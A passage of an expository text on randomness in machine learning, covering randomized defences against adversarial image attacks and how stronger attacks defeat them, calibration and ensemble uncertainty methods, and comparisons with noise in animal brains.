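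## Randomness as an unpredictable defence at test time

Randomized smoothing needs random numbers only to estimate an average, but other defences rely on randomness being unpredictable. They alter the image or the network at random for every answer, in the hope that an attacker cannot predict the changes and plan around them. Raff and others proposed such a defence in 2019 and argued that even an all-powerful attacker could not easily get around a random decision process.

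### Noisy gradients and how attackers average them

Randomness in a network makes the attacker's gradient, the list of slopes for all the pixels, partly random.

Suppose a defence adds a small, rapidly varying random ripple to the output of the toy cat detector. The ripple hardly affects the answers but greatly affects the slopes. The true slopes are +0.01 or −0.01, and each slope the attacker computes has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single gradient then gives the right direction for only 54% of the pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.01 lowers the total by about 0.08 instead of 1, so the answer for an image that scored 0.5 doesn't change. If the attacker averages the slopes over 100 draws of the ripple, the error shrinks to 0.01 and 84% of the directions are right. The total then falls by about 0.68, which is enough to change the answer for that image.

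Engineers call this averaging expectation over transformation. It defeats defences whose robustness is only gradient masking caused by randomness.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the six dropped some of a network's activations at random, and another randomly resized and padded each image. The new attacks reduced the robust accuracy of both to 0%. The attacker in these tests knew the whole network and the probabilities behind its random choices, but not the choices it would make on a given run.

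Averaging made attacks on randomized defences much stronger, but evaluations could still use weak attacks. Raff and others had applied many random transformations to each image, such as crops, blurs and colour shifts. Some of these have no usable slope, so their evaluation replaced the transformations with small networks trained to imitate them. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that the networks imitated the transformations poorly. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, the defence kept 52% accuracy against the imitation-based attack, but only 25% against an attack that used exact slopes wherever they existed.

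They then built the most robust defence of this type that they could, using only transformations whose gradients can be computed exactly. Its accuracy was 71% under the usual attack with averaged gradients, but 6% under an attack designed for gradients that vary a lot between random draws. Averaging ten gradients per step, as the evaluators of the noisy V1 front end did, therefore does not guarantee an attack close to the best one.

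### Two networks and a coin

Randomness can also give protection that an attacker cannot remove by averaging. Suppose network A misreads a photograph after change *a* but not after change *b*, network B misreads it after *b* but not after *a*, and the limit on the attack rules out making both changes at once. An attacker who knows which network is running always succeeds. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the network for each answer, either change works only half the time, and the attacker cannot do better without seeing the result of the toss.

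If an altered photograph has an independent 50% chance of being misclassified each time it is submitted, an attacker who can submit it ten times and needs only one wrong answer succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or more than 99.9%.

Adding more networks gives limited protection against repeated attempts. If the defence picks among *M* equally likely networks, each of which can be fooled individually, an attacker who targets one of them will succeed at least once in *M* attempts on average. Ten networks with no weakness in common would cut the success rate of a single attempt to 10%, but at least one of 44 attempts would succeed 99% of the time.

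Averaging the networks' scores can be worse than choosing a network at random. Suppose a positive score means a right answer, and an attack on the first photograph moves A's score from +1 to −4 but leaves B's at +1. The average is −1.5, which is a wrong answer. On a second photograph, an attack lowers B's score in the same way and leaves A's at +1. An attacker can therefore fool each network on only one of the two photographs, but can fool the average on both. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a random choice among classifiers is never less robust than the least robust of them, and gives an example in which their average is less robust than every one of them.

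### When a fixed rule can replace the coin

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treated attack and defence as a game. The defender picks a classifier, the attacker picks the input changes that most damage its accuracy, and the defender can then find a classifier that handles those changes better. They showed that this cycle never ends if neither side uses randomness, and that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better. On CIFAR-10, their mixture kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

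In 2023 Gnecco-Heredia and others proved an apparently opposite result, that for any randomized classifier choosing between two answers, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. Let *h* be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "cat" for a given picture, and consider the fixed rule "answer 'cat' whenever *h* is above a threshold", with the threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the worst an attacker can do to one cat photograph is to lower *h* to 0.7. The randomized classifier then gets it wrong 30% of the time, and the fixed rule gets it wrong for the 30% of thresholds above 0.7. The same holds for dog photographs, except that the attacker raises *h*. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed rules have the same error rate as the randomized classifier, so at least one of them does no worse.

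One such rule is to run both networks and answer "cat" if either does. Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and all have the weakness described above. The rule is right on every attacked cat, because one network always resists, and wrong on every attacked dog. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as the coin's. Repeated attempts do not lower the rule's accuracy, but ten attempts lower the coin's to 0.1%.

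The two theorems are compatible because Pinot and colleagues penalised the attacker for changing images. Suppose the attacker gains 1 point for every error and loses 0.6 for every altered photograph. Against the coin, an attack gains 0.5 on average, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker leaves every photograph alone. Against the fixed rule, altering a photograph of a dog always gains 1, so the attacker alters all the dogs. Randomness can therefore offer something a fixed rule cannot when attacks carry a large enough penalty, but the best fixed rule is at least as good when there is no penalty.

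To apply the fixed rule, the defender must compute *h*. This takes two runs for a coin toss between two networks, but an average over all the noise for a network with random noise. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a more practical recipe, in which the defender draws the random numbers once, in advance, and always takes a majority vote over the same draws.

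A counting argument shows why this can work. Suppose a randomized classifier is right 90% of the time on each attacked picture. The chance that the majority of *n* draws is wrong on a given picture is then at most 0.6ⁿ. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of CIFAR-10 size, so with 34,000 draws it is almost certain that one fixed set gives the right majority on all of them, and an attacker gains nothing by knowing the draws. The argument requires the randomized classifier to be right more than half the time, so it doesn't apply to the 50:50 coin. Ahmadi and colleagues also tried their method on an existing defence that uses random filters, and found that removing the randomness improved its accuracy under several attacks.

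### An attacker who asks again

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, measured how repeated attempts affect randomized smoothing. Their attacker kept submitting the same unaltered picture until the system made a mistake. They named the effect the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in.

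They compared ordinary smoothing with a version that reset its random numbers before every prediction, so that it always used the same noisy copies. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the network and grouped the results to simulate votes of different sizes. The fixed version gives the same answer every time someone submits the same image, so its accuracy stayed constant. The random version's accuracy fell with every further attempt and ended up below the fixed version's at every vote size, including the 100 copies that Cohen and colleagues used.

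The losses come from close votes. If 55% of noisy copies give the right answer, a majority of 100 copies is right about 82% of the time, but it is right ten times in a row only 13% of the time. If 70% of copies are right, the majority is almost always right. Cohen and colleagues' full procedure abstains when the vote is close, which would prevent many of these errors but leave the user without an answer.

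Lucas and colleagues then attacked both versions with PGD. With about five or more noisy copies, the two were equally robust, so the robustness came from averaging over copies, whether or not the copies were new each time. They got a similar result with a defence that adds noise to an image and then refines it with a deterministic procedure.

Once the noise is fixed, the certified radius no longer holds, because it applies to the average over all possible noise and not to a small set of copies that the attacker knows. An attacker could in principle exploit those copies, but in the experiments PGD attacks were hardly more successful when the copies were known. Lucas and colleagues advise engineers to avoid randomness where they can, and to publish a deterministic version of any randomized defence so that others can test it more easily.

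### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

The longest argument about test-time randomness concerns diffusion purification, which Nie and others introduced in 2022 as DiffPure. Like Carlini and colleagues' version of smoothing, DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. But it removes the noise in many small steps, most of which add a little fresh noise, and it normally runs once per answer instead of taking a vote.

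DiffPure's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is about 90%, and Nie and others reported about 71% against changes of up to 8 of the 255 colour steps. Computing the exact gradient through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so early evaluators approximated it or averaged too few draws. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) computed the full gradient and averaged 20 draws at each of 200 attack steps. It compared the result with the original evaluation and with later ones by Chen and others and by Lee and Kim.

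| Evaluation of DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Attack that ignores the purifier's slopes | 81.4% |
| Nie and others (2022) | 71.3% |
| Chen and others (2023) | 53.5% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | 51.1% |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | 45.8% |

Doubling the number of attack steps or averaged draws made no further difference, so this kind of attack had probably reached its limit. These attacks take a lot of computation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, needed about seven days on eight graphics processors to run a similar attack on 1,024 ImageNet photographs.

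Liu and colleagues then tested how much of the remaining robustness depends on keeping the random draws secret. They built a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion model, which classified 86% of clean images correctly, and gave the attacker some or all of the random numbers the defence would use.

| Random numbers the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.4% |
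| Noise added while denoising | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

The same classifier without purification scored 0%, so purification removes part of the attack. But nearly two-thirds of the measured robustness disappeared when the attacker knew all the random draws.

Liu and colleagues regard the lost part as real protection. In another test, the attacker knew 128 possible sets of random numbers but not which one the defence would draw, and averaged the attack over all 128. This damaged the network much less than an attack on a single known set. They concluded that no single change works well against every draw, so randomness protects the network even when the attacker knows the possible sets. As with the coin, the attacker has to commit to one change before the draw.

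Lucas and colleagues had concluded that randomness was not the source of DiffPure's robustness. DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with fixed noise, compared with 88% for the original, and alternating among three sets of noise restored accuracy to 88%. The two studies used different tests.

1. Lucas and colleagues fixed only the noise added at the start, which they took to be the only random part of the defence. In Liu and colleagues' test, revealing that noise alone cost the defence just 1.9 percentage points, because the noise added during denoising remained secret.
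2. Their attack was weak. It left the original DiffPure with 88%, about the same as its accuracy on clean images, so it had found hardly any adversarial examples that a fixed seed could expose.
3. Most of their other evidence concerned randomized smoothing, which averages over many copies. Averaging produces a smooth response that is hard to attack even when the copies are known. DiffPure uses one draw per answer, and Liu and colleagues found that its response to a single known draw is steep.

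So Lucas and colleagues' conclusion holds for defences that average, and their figures for DiffPure understate how much it depends on secrecy.

### Compression and the part due to randomness

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moves an attacked image further from the original, contrary to the usual account that it moves the image closer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between attacked images and their originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it.

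They then took many slightly altered versions of one image, spread around it at a radius of about 1.0, and purified them all. The radius of the results grew to 3.3 when each purification used fresh random numbers, but shrank to 0.24 when they all used the same ones. Purification therefore moves the whole neighbourhood of the image to a new place that depends on the random draw, and shrinks it to about a quarter of its original radius.

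The squeezing does protect the classifier, because it makes the attacker's change much smaller. If a purifier keeps 23% of a change, an attack of eight colour steps reaches the classifier as roughly two. Liu and Wei compared purifiers by the share of a random change that survived and by their accuracy when the attacker knew all the random numbers.

| Purifier on CIFAR-10 | Share of a change that survives | Accuracy, draws known |
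|---|---|---|
| Standard, little noise | 0.42 | 1.0% |
| Denoising without fresh noise | 0.28 | 10.9% |
| Standard, usual noise | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| Standard, more noise | 0.20 | 35.3% |
| Denoising only, no noise at the start | 0.20 | 34.9% |

Accuracy rises as less of the change survives purification, and the relationship is nearly the same for all the purifiers. Liu and Wei predicted accuracy fairly well from the share that survives and the size of change the classifier can withstand by itself. For the standard purifier, they predicted 26.0% and measured 23.7%.

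The squeezing comes from what the diffusion model has learned about natural images. In a simple case where images follow a bell curve, each denoising step multiplies a deviation from the average image by

1 − *step size* / *variance*

With a step size of 0.01, a deviation along a direction in which natural images vary a lot (a variance of 1) shrinks to 99% of its size after one denoising step and 90% after ten. Along a direction in which they vary little (a variance of 0.02), it shrinks to 50% after one step and 0.1% after ten. Attacks mostly use low-variance directions, so denoising removes much of the attack while leaving the picture's content largely intact.

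The rest of the measured robustness comes from the attacker not knowing the random draws. The standard purifier's accuracy was 71.9% against plain PGD and 59.3% against PGD with averaged gradients, but only 23.7% when the attacker knew the draws. Attacks designed for two different draws pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.08. Averaging an attack over draws helped little, since the result had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack on the draw actually used.

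Suppose the best attack on a given draw would succeed if it moved the image by 0.3 in one particular direction, and the attacker can move the image by at most 1. An attack with a correlation of 0.17 moves it by only 0.17 in that direction and fails, while one with a correlation above 0.3 would succeed. Liu and Wei's measurements are consistent with this, but none of their attacks had a correlation between 0.2 and 1, so they could not test how quickly the protection would disappear as attacks improved.

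They call this part of the robustness gradient masking. The term is fair if the attacker might learn the random draws, since adversarial examples exist for each one. If the draws stay secret, the attacker has to choose a change that works on average, and the protection is as real as in the coin example. Repeated attempts would still weaken it, by an amount that can't be calculated from average accuracy alone. If DiffPure had a 46% chance of classifying each attacked image correctly, its accuracy after ten attempts would be 0.04%, but if it were always right on 46% of the images and always wrong on the others, its accuracy would stay at 46%.

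The random draws may also hide less than these tests suggest. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed image changes of up to four colour steps against one diffusion purifier, averaging over its noise, and used them unaltered on other purifiers. The changes succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against filters, image compression and other diffusion models. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which may have helped the changes transfer, although changes designed on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones. If different purifiers share weaknesses, a defender gains little by switching among them at random, because the same change can defeat several of them.

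Keeping the random draws secret also adds less protection than it seems to when the defence is compared with a noise-free system. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network from 2018 kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of the same size as those that left DiffPure with 46%. That network was deterministic, so it had no draws to hide, and an attacker could gain nothing by repeating the same attempt.

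Liu and Wei compare purification with the theory that vision is Bayesian inference, since the denoising steps combine the image with a prior learned from natural images. A purifier that works on pixels resembles a brain that applies its prior only in the retina, and they suggest that a system might be more robust if it applied a prior at every stage. Each denoising step resembles a step of Langevin dynamics, in which the drift shrinks the differences between inputs. If the comparison with brains holds, it suggests that a good prior makes vision robust, whether or not the brain draws samples from the posterior.

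### Secret noise in animals

Software can realistically face an attacker who knows every random draw, because anyone who learns the seed of a pseudorandom number generator can reproduce its output. Nobody can reproduce a brain's noise this way, because the brain's exact state never recurs. The fairer test for an animal therefore assumes an attacker who knows at most the statistics of its noise, and under that test the unpredictability of each draw counts as protection.

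Such an attacker can still average out the noise. Guo and colleagues in effect did this. Their model of monkey neurons learned typical responses from many noisy recordings, and their attacks worked despite fresh noise. Natural selection can also average out noise, without a model of the victim. An anglerfish's lure should spread through a population if it attracts enough prey over thousands of encounters, however much the prey's responses vary.

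When an animal's judgement is noisy, repeated attempts favour whichever side needs only one success. A small fish that passes a lure 20 times, with a 5% chance of biting each time, has a 64% chance of being eaten, while a noise-free fish whose judgement fell slightly on the safe side would never bite. A bird looking for a moth on bark, however, needs to notice it only once. If the bird has a 50% chance of noticing the moth at each glance, it will almost certainly find it within ten glances, while a noise-free bird that missed it once would keep missing it from the same viewpoint.

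A predator loses more from a failed attack than someone querying a program does, because it uses energy and may reveal itself. Such a predator is closer to the attacker in Pinot and colleagues' game, who gives up when success is too uncertain. Unpredictable prey could then be safer than prey with a fixed response, even if a persistent predator would eventually catch either one.

These calculations treat successive attempts as independent, but slow changes in brain state make them correlated. A drowsy bird that overlooks a moth will probably overlook it at the next glance too, so ten glances amount to fewer than ten independent chances to spot it.

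## Stochastic ensembles and calibrated confidence

Engineers also use randomness to estimate how much confidence to place in a network's answer. In a stochastic ensemble, they run several randomly varied versions of a model on the same input and average or compare the answers. Disagreement among the versions represents uncertainty, as trial-to-trial variability does in the neural sampling hypothesis.

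### Expected calibration error

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute expected calibration error. An engineer sorts a model's predictions into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The table shows 100 invented predictions.

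| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 12 (60%) | 0 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 41 (82%) | 14 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.10, or 10%.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose a classifier reports 80% confidence for every picture and is right on 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the foggy ones. If half the pictures are foggy, its calibration error is zero, although its confidence is 15 points off for both kinds. Researchers therefore also use the log score, the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model gets the best expected log score only by reporting the true probabilities.

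Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that neural networks in 2017 were usually overconfident, with calibration errors of about 4% to 10%. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, had a calibration error of 16.5%. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, further training tends to make it more confident, because that can still reduce its training loss.

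Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two categories, log-odds of 4 mean 98% confidence. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds to 2, which means 88%. The engineer picks the temperature that works best on images held back from training, and the network's answers stay the same. This cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Temperature scaling uses no randomness and almost no extra computation, so any method that uses noise to improve calibration has to outperform it.

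### Averaging models that disagree

Suppose three models classify the same picture and give "cat" probabilities of 98%, 95% and 20%, which average to 71%. The first two models may have been overconfident, and averaging in the third model's lower probability corrects for that. If the third had also given 95%, the average would have been 96%, and averaging would have corrected nothing.

Disagreement between models also helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose three models must choose among cat, dog and fox. For a badly blurred picture, each model gives every animal a probability of one third. For a sharp picture of an unfamiliar breed, the first is certain of cat, the second of dog and the third of fox. The average is one third for each animal in both cases, but the models disagree only about the second picture. More training data wouldn't make the blurred picture clearer, so that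 uncertainty is called aleatoric. More examples of the breed would probably settle the second case, so that uncertainty is called epistemic.

Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, puts numbers on this:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the models + disagreement

Averaging the three "cat" probabilities gives a prediction with an entropy of 0.87 bits. The individual models' predictions have an average entropy of 0.38 bits, and the remaining 0.49 bits come from disagreement between the models.

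An ensemble's confidence in its answer can never exceed the average confidence of its members in theirs. This improves calibration when the members are overconfident and worsens it when they are not. Suppose three calibrated models each report 80% confidence on a two-way choice, are right 80% of the time, and make independent mistakes. When all three agree, their average confidence is 80%, but they are right 98% of the time. When they split two to one, the average confidence in the majority's answer is 60%, but that answer is right 80% of the time. The ensemble is more accurate than any member but less well calibrated. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that dropout and ensembles captured extra uncertainty about the model on ordinary tabular data, which raised their calibration errors.

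### Three ways to make the models differ

The method that takes the least computation uses one network. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and running the same input through the network many times, with different units silenced on each run. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii and had them predict a value far beyond the data. With dropout off, the network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. Leaving dropout on still produced an absurd value, but the spread was wide enough to serve as a warning.

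"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, with each random silencing of units serving as a draw from a posterior over the network's weights. The approximation is crude. If a unit adds 2 to the output and dropout silences it 10% of the time, its contribution has a variance of 2² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. A true posterior would narrow as data accumulated, but this variance changes only if training changes the weights or the engineer changes the dropout rate.

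Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, instead trained several complete networks and averaged their probabilities. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the same training data in a different random order. On ImageNet, one network had an error rate of 22.2%, five had 19.1%, and ten had 18.7%. When they trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, the ensemble became much less certain, while test-time dropout still gave some confident answers. The networks in a deep ensemble don't change after training, so the ensemble always gives the same answer to the same input.

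The third method aims to sample the weights from the posterior and average over them, as a Bayesian neural network does. The engineer uses Langevin dynamics, which here means taking small steps down the slope of the training loss and adding noise. After a settling period, the engineer saves the weights at intervals and averages the predictions of the saved networks.

### Confidence on corrupted images

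Calibration on familiar data is a weak test, since temperature scaling passes it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tuned several methods on clean data and then tested them on 80 combinations of corruption type and strength. The deep ensemble had ten members, and the dropout network made 128 passes per image. The table gives calibration errors on CIFAR-10 at three points across the range of difficulty.

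| Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Test-time dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |

Under mild corruption, the noise-free method did as well as dropout and slightly better than the ensemble. It did worse under stronger corruption, because a temperature that suits clean pictures leaves the network too confident about blurred ones. The ensemble's advantage did not come from its size alone, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from its first five members.

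The ranking has held up in newer tests on the same kind of data. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, tested an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 pictures at the strongest level of corruption. A single network had a calibration error of 32%, test-time dropout 25% and a deep ensemble 21%. All three classified 56% to 58% of the pictures correctly, so calibration improved with almost no gain in accuracy. Even the deep ensemble was still far too confident.

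### Diversity against randomness

Deep ensembles usually perform better than dropout, even though dropout draws new random numbers at every pass and an ensemble draws none after training. To find out why, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how often pairs of networks disagreed. Networks that started from different random weights made quite different predictions, although they were about equally accurate. Versions of a single trained network made by applying dropout or adding random noise gave predictions close to the original network's. This contrast was stronger for harder problems and more powerful networks.

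This matters because, as with parallel copies of a neural sampler, averaging removes only the errors that the predictions do not share. If each of *n* predictions has an error variance of V, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the average has an error variance of

V × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Suppose dropout samples have a correlation of 0.9 and ensemble members a correlation of 0.5, and a single prediction has variance V. Averaging a hundred dropout samples reduces the variance to about 0.90V, and adding more samples cannot reduce it further. Averaging five ensemble members reduces it to 0.60V. So randomness helps by making the predictions differ, and training each network from its own random start makes them differ more than applying dropout to one trained network.

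Ensembles lose their advantage when their members are alike. BatchEnsemble saves memory by having its members share one set of weights, which each member multiplies by a few learned numbers of its own. Zamyatin and colleagues found that on clean CIFAR-10 images its members' disagreement was 0.002, compared with 0.037 for a deep ensemble and 0.022 for dropout. Its calibration was almost the same as a single network's. They note that earlier, more favourable results came from larger networks trained for longer.

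Full deep ensembles can fail in the same way. In *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025), the disagreement among five networks predicted their errors well when the test data differed strongly from the training data (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.45 for dropout). With milder differences, the ensemble's correlation fell to about 0.04, while dropout's correlations were 0.21 and 0.42. The five networks had probably learned nearly the same thing. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) found a ten-member ensemble overconfident in predicting how a car's bumper beam deforms. Dropout with learned rates was well calibrated and took a tenth of the computation to train. The designs varied in only two ways, which may be why the ten networks disagreed too little.

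If small disturbances to a trained network add something that training from separate starts does not, combining the two should work better than either alone. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* by training each of their models 30 times and adding approximate posterior noise around each finished network. The noise helped single networks, but in ensembles of ten or twenty, the plain version was generally better on familiar data. The noisy ensembles were slightly better on unfamiliar data, but this gain often came with worse performance on familiar data.

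### Better samples from the posterior

The noise in that experiment came from simple approximations, so a more faithful sampler might do better. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) came as close as anyone had to sampling the true posterior of a modern network. They used 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The sampled networks beat deep ensembles on test data that resembled the training data, but generalised surprisingly poorly when the test data differed.

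Later that year, Izmailov and others traced much of the problem to gaps in the training data. If one pixel is black in every training image, the data provide no information about its weight, so the posterior leaves that weight as random as the prior did. This is harmless while the pixel stays black, but when it is bright in a noisy image, every sampled network adds its own random contribution. Ordinary training usually includes a penalty that shrinks unused weights to zero, so an ordinary network ignores the pixel. Sampling correctly from a posterior therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, because the posterior can still reflect a poor prior or gaps in the data.

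Newer samplers need far less computation and get their variety from deep ensembles. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts one sampler from each member of an ensemble, so the separate starts find different solutions and the sampler explores the area around each. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reported that sampling adds about 25% to the computation needed to train the ensemble.

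Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that such samplers now match or beat deep ensembles. With an 11-million-weight network on CIFAR-10, the ensemble gave the right answer a typical probability of 74%, and the sampler raised this to 77%. For a 22-million-weight network on another image set, the figure rose from 37% to 46% with no change in accuracy. Both results come from Sommer's research group. On 30 sets of tabular data, *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) found that the same sampler improved the log score of the ensemble it started from by only less than half a percent, and a second sampler usually made it worse. Sampling weights well can improve confidence slightly more than a deep ensemble does, but most of the improvement over a single network comes from training several.

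### Asking a language model the same question again

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and normally draws each token at random from a distribution it has computed. Asking the same question repeatedly can therefore give different answers, and how often they agree can serve as a measure of confidence.

In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and others introduced self-consistency. They had a model reason through each question many times, typically 40, and kept the most common final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The chosen answer was also more likely to be right when more of the attempts agreed on it.

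Counting is harder when the answers are sentences, because a model can word one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and others described in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning:

1. Draw several answers to the same question, for example ten.
2. Use a language model to check each pair, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

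If ten answers all have different wordings, the entropy of the wordings is 3.3 bits, which suggests complete uncertainty. But if eight of them mean "Canberra" and two mean "Sydney", the semantic entropy is only 0.7 bits. Farquhar and others found that semantic entropy predicted errors better than measures that ignored meaning.

Sampling is needed to estimate the probability that a model's answer has a particular meaning. An engineer can compute the probability of any one sentence exactly, but the probability of a meaning is the sum over every sentence that expresses it, and there are too many to list. If the model answers a multiple-choice question immediately with a single letter, the engineer can read the probabilities directly, without sampling.

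Agreement among samples measures what a model tends to say, which may not be true. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers. A vote among 40 samples is then almost always right. If the model still gives the right answer 40% of the time but repeats one popular misconception 50% of the time, the vote is right only about 25% of the time with 40 samples and about 2% with 400. Agreement is also higher in the second case, so a confidence score based on it would rate the mistaken answer as more reliable. Farquhar and others accordingly claim only that their method detects answers that are wrong and arbitrary, not errors that a model has learned and repeats consistently.

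One remedy, as in a deep ensemble, would be to consult separately trained models, but this helps less than it might because language models learn from much the same text. In 2025 Elliot Kim and others compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors.

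### Which method resembles a sampling brain

A cortex that samples would keep its connections fixed during a glance and draw possible causes of the image. Repeated sampling from a language model is the closest AI analogue, since one fixed network draws repeatedly from a distribution over answers and a later stage counts the results. In both cases, if the distribution is wrong, drawing more samples can increase confidence in a mistake.

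The other methods vary the network. Test-time dropout resembles the brain's unreliable synapses, and Gal and Ghahramani's argument also covers a variant that silences connections instead of units. But these samples represent uncertainty about what the network has learned, not about what is in the picture. If the comparison with artificial networks holds, they would also stay close to one solution and give little information about unfamiliar scenes. Noisy changes to synaptic strengths could sample a posterior over connections, but probably too slowly to produce several different judgments within a glance.

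Deep ensembles have no obvious counterpart inside one animal, which develops only one visual cortex. They are more like the crowd in Mozer and colleagues' account of the cake experiment, in which each person knows different cakes. So the standard method for getting reliable confidence from networks is the one that least resembles neural sampling. The cortex may still sample, since an animal with only one visual system may have to rely on samples from it.

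### Ensembles against an attacker

Unlike random corruption, an attacker searches for a network's weaknesses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built a defence against such attacks that uses several ideas from biology. It turns each picture into four copies at different resolutions and adds random noise, small shifts, and changes of contrast and colour to imitate the eye's small movements. One network classifies all the copies together. The defence also takes a separate prediction from many of the network's layers, because when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, earlier layers often still predict dog.

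To keep an error in one layer from swaying the result, they replaced the simple average with CrossMax, which adjusts the scores so that no layer or category dominates and then uses an intermediate score for each category, such as the third highest among the layers. They reported that, without adversarial training, this gave robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against changes of up to 8 of the 255 colour steps. The CIFAR-100 result would have been better than that of the best existing defence.

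A few months later, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported an attack that cut the robust accuracy to nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that their code had exceeded the limit of 8 steps. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and in each round the code measured the limit from the picture altered in the previous round instead of the original. The changes reached about 16 steps after two rounds and 31 after four, and could in principle have reached 160. The attackers acknowledged the mistake.

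Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues then published a corrected evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). They trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset, adding one improvement to the attack at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
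| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Designed against a version that uses a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Most of the reported robustness was gradient masking. Random noise made the gradients erratic, and CrossMax hid the useful direction from the attacker. Fort reported a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that combines 54 layers. Even so, the corrected CIFAR-10 figure is far below the 47% that the 2018 adversarially trained network kept.

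Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as errors. The network called an altered picture of a house a road and an altered picture of a sea a mountain, and a lecture audience was misled in the same way. The argument is plausible, given how strongly Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's larger changes affected people. But two pictures, with answers limited to a short list, cannot show how often attacks mislead people this way.

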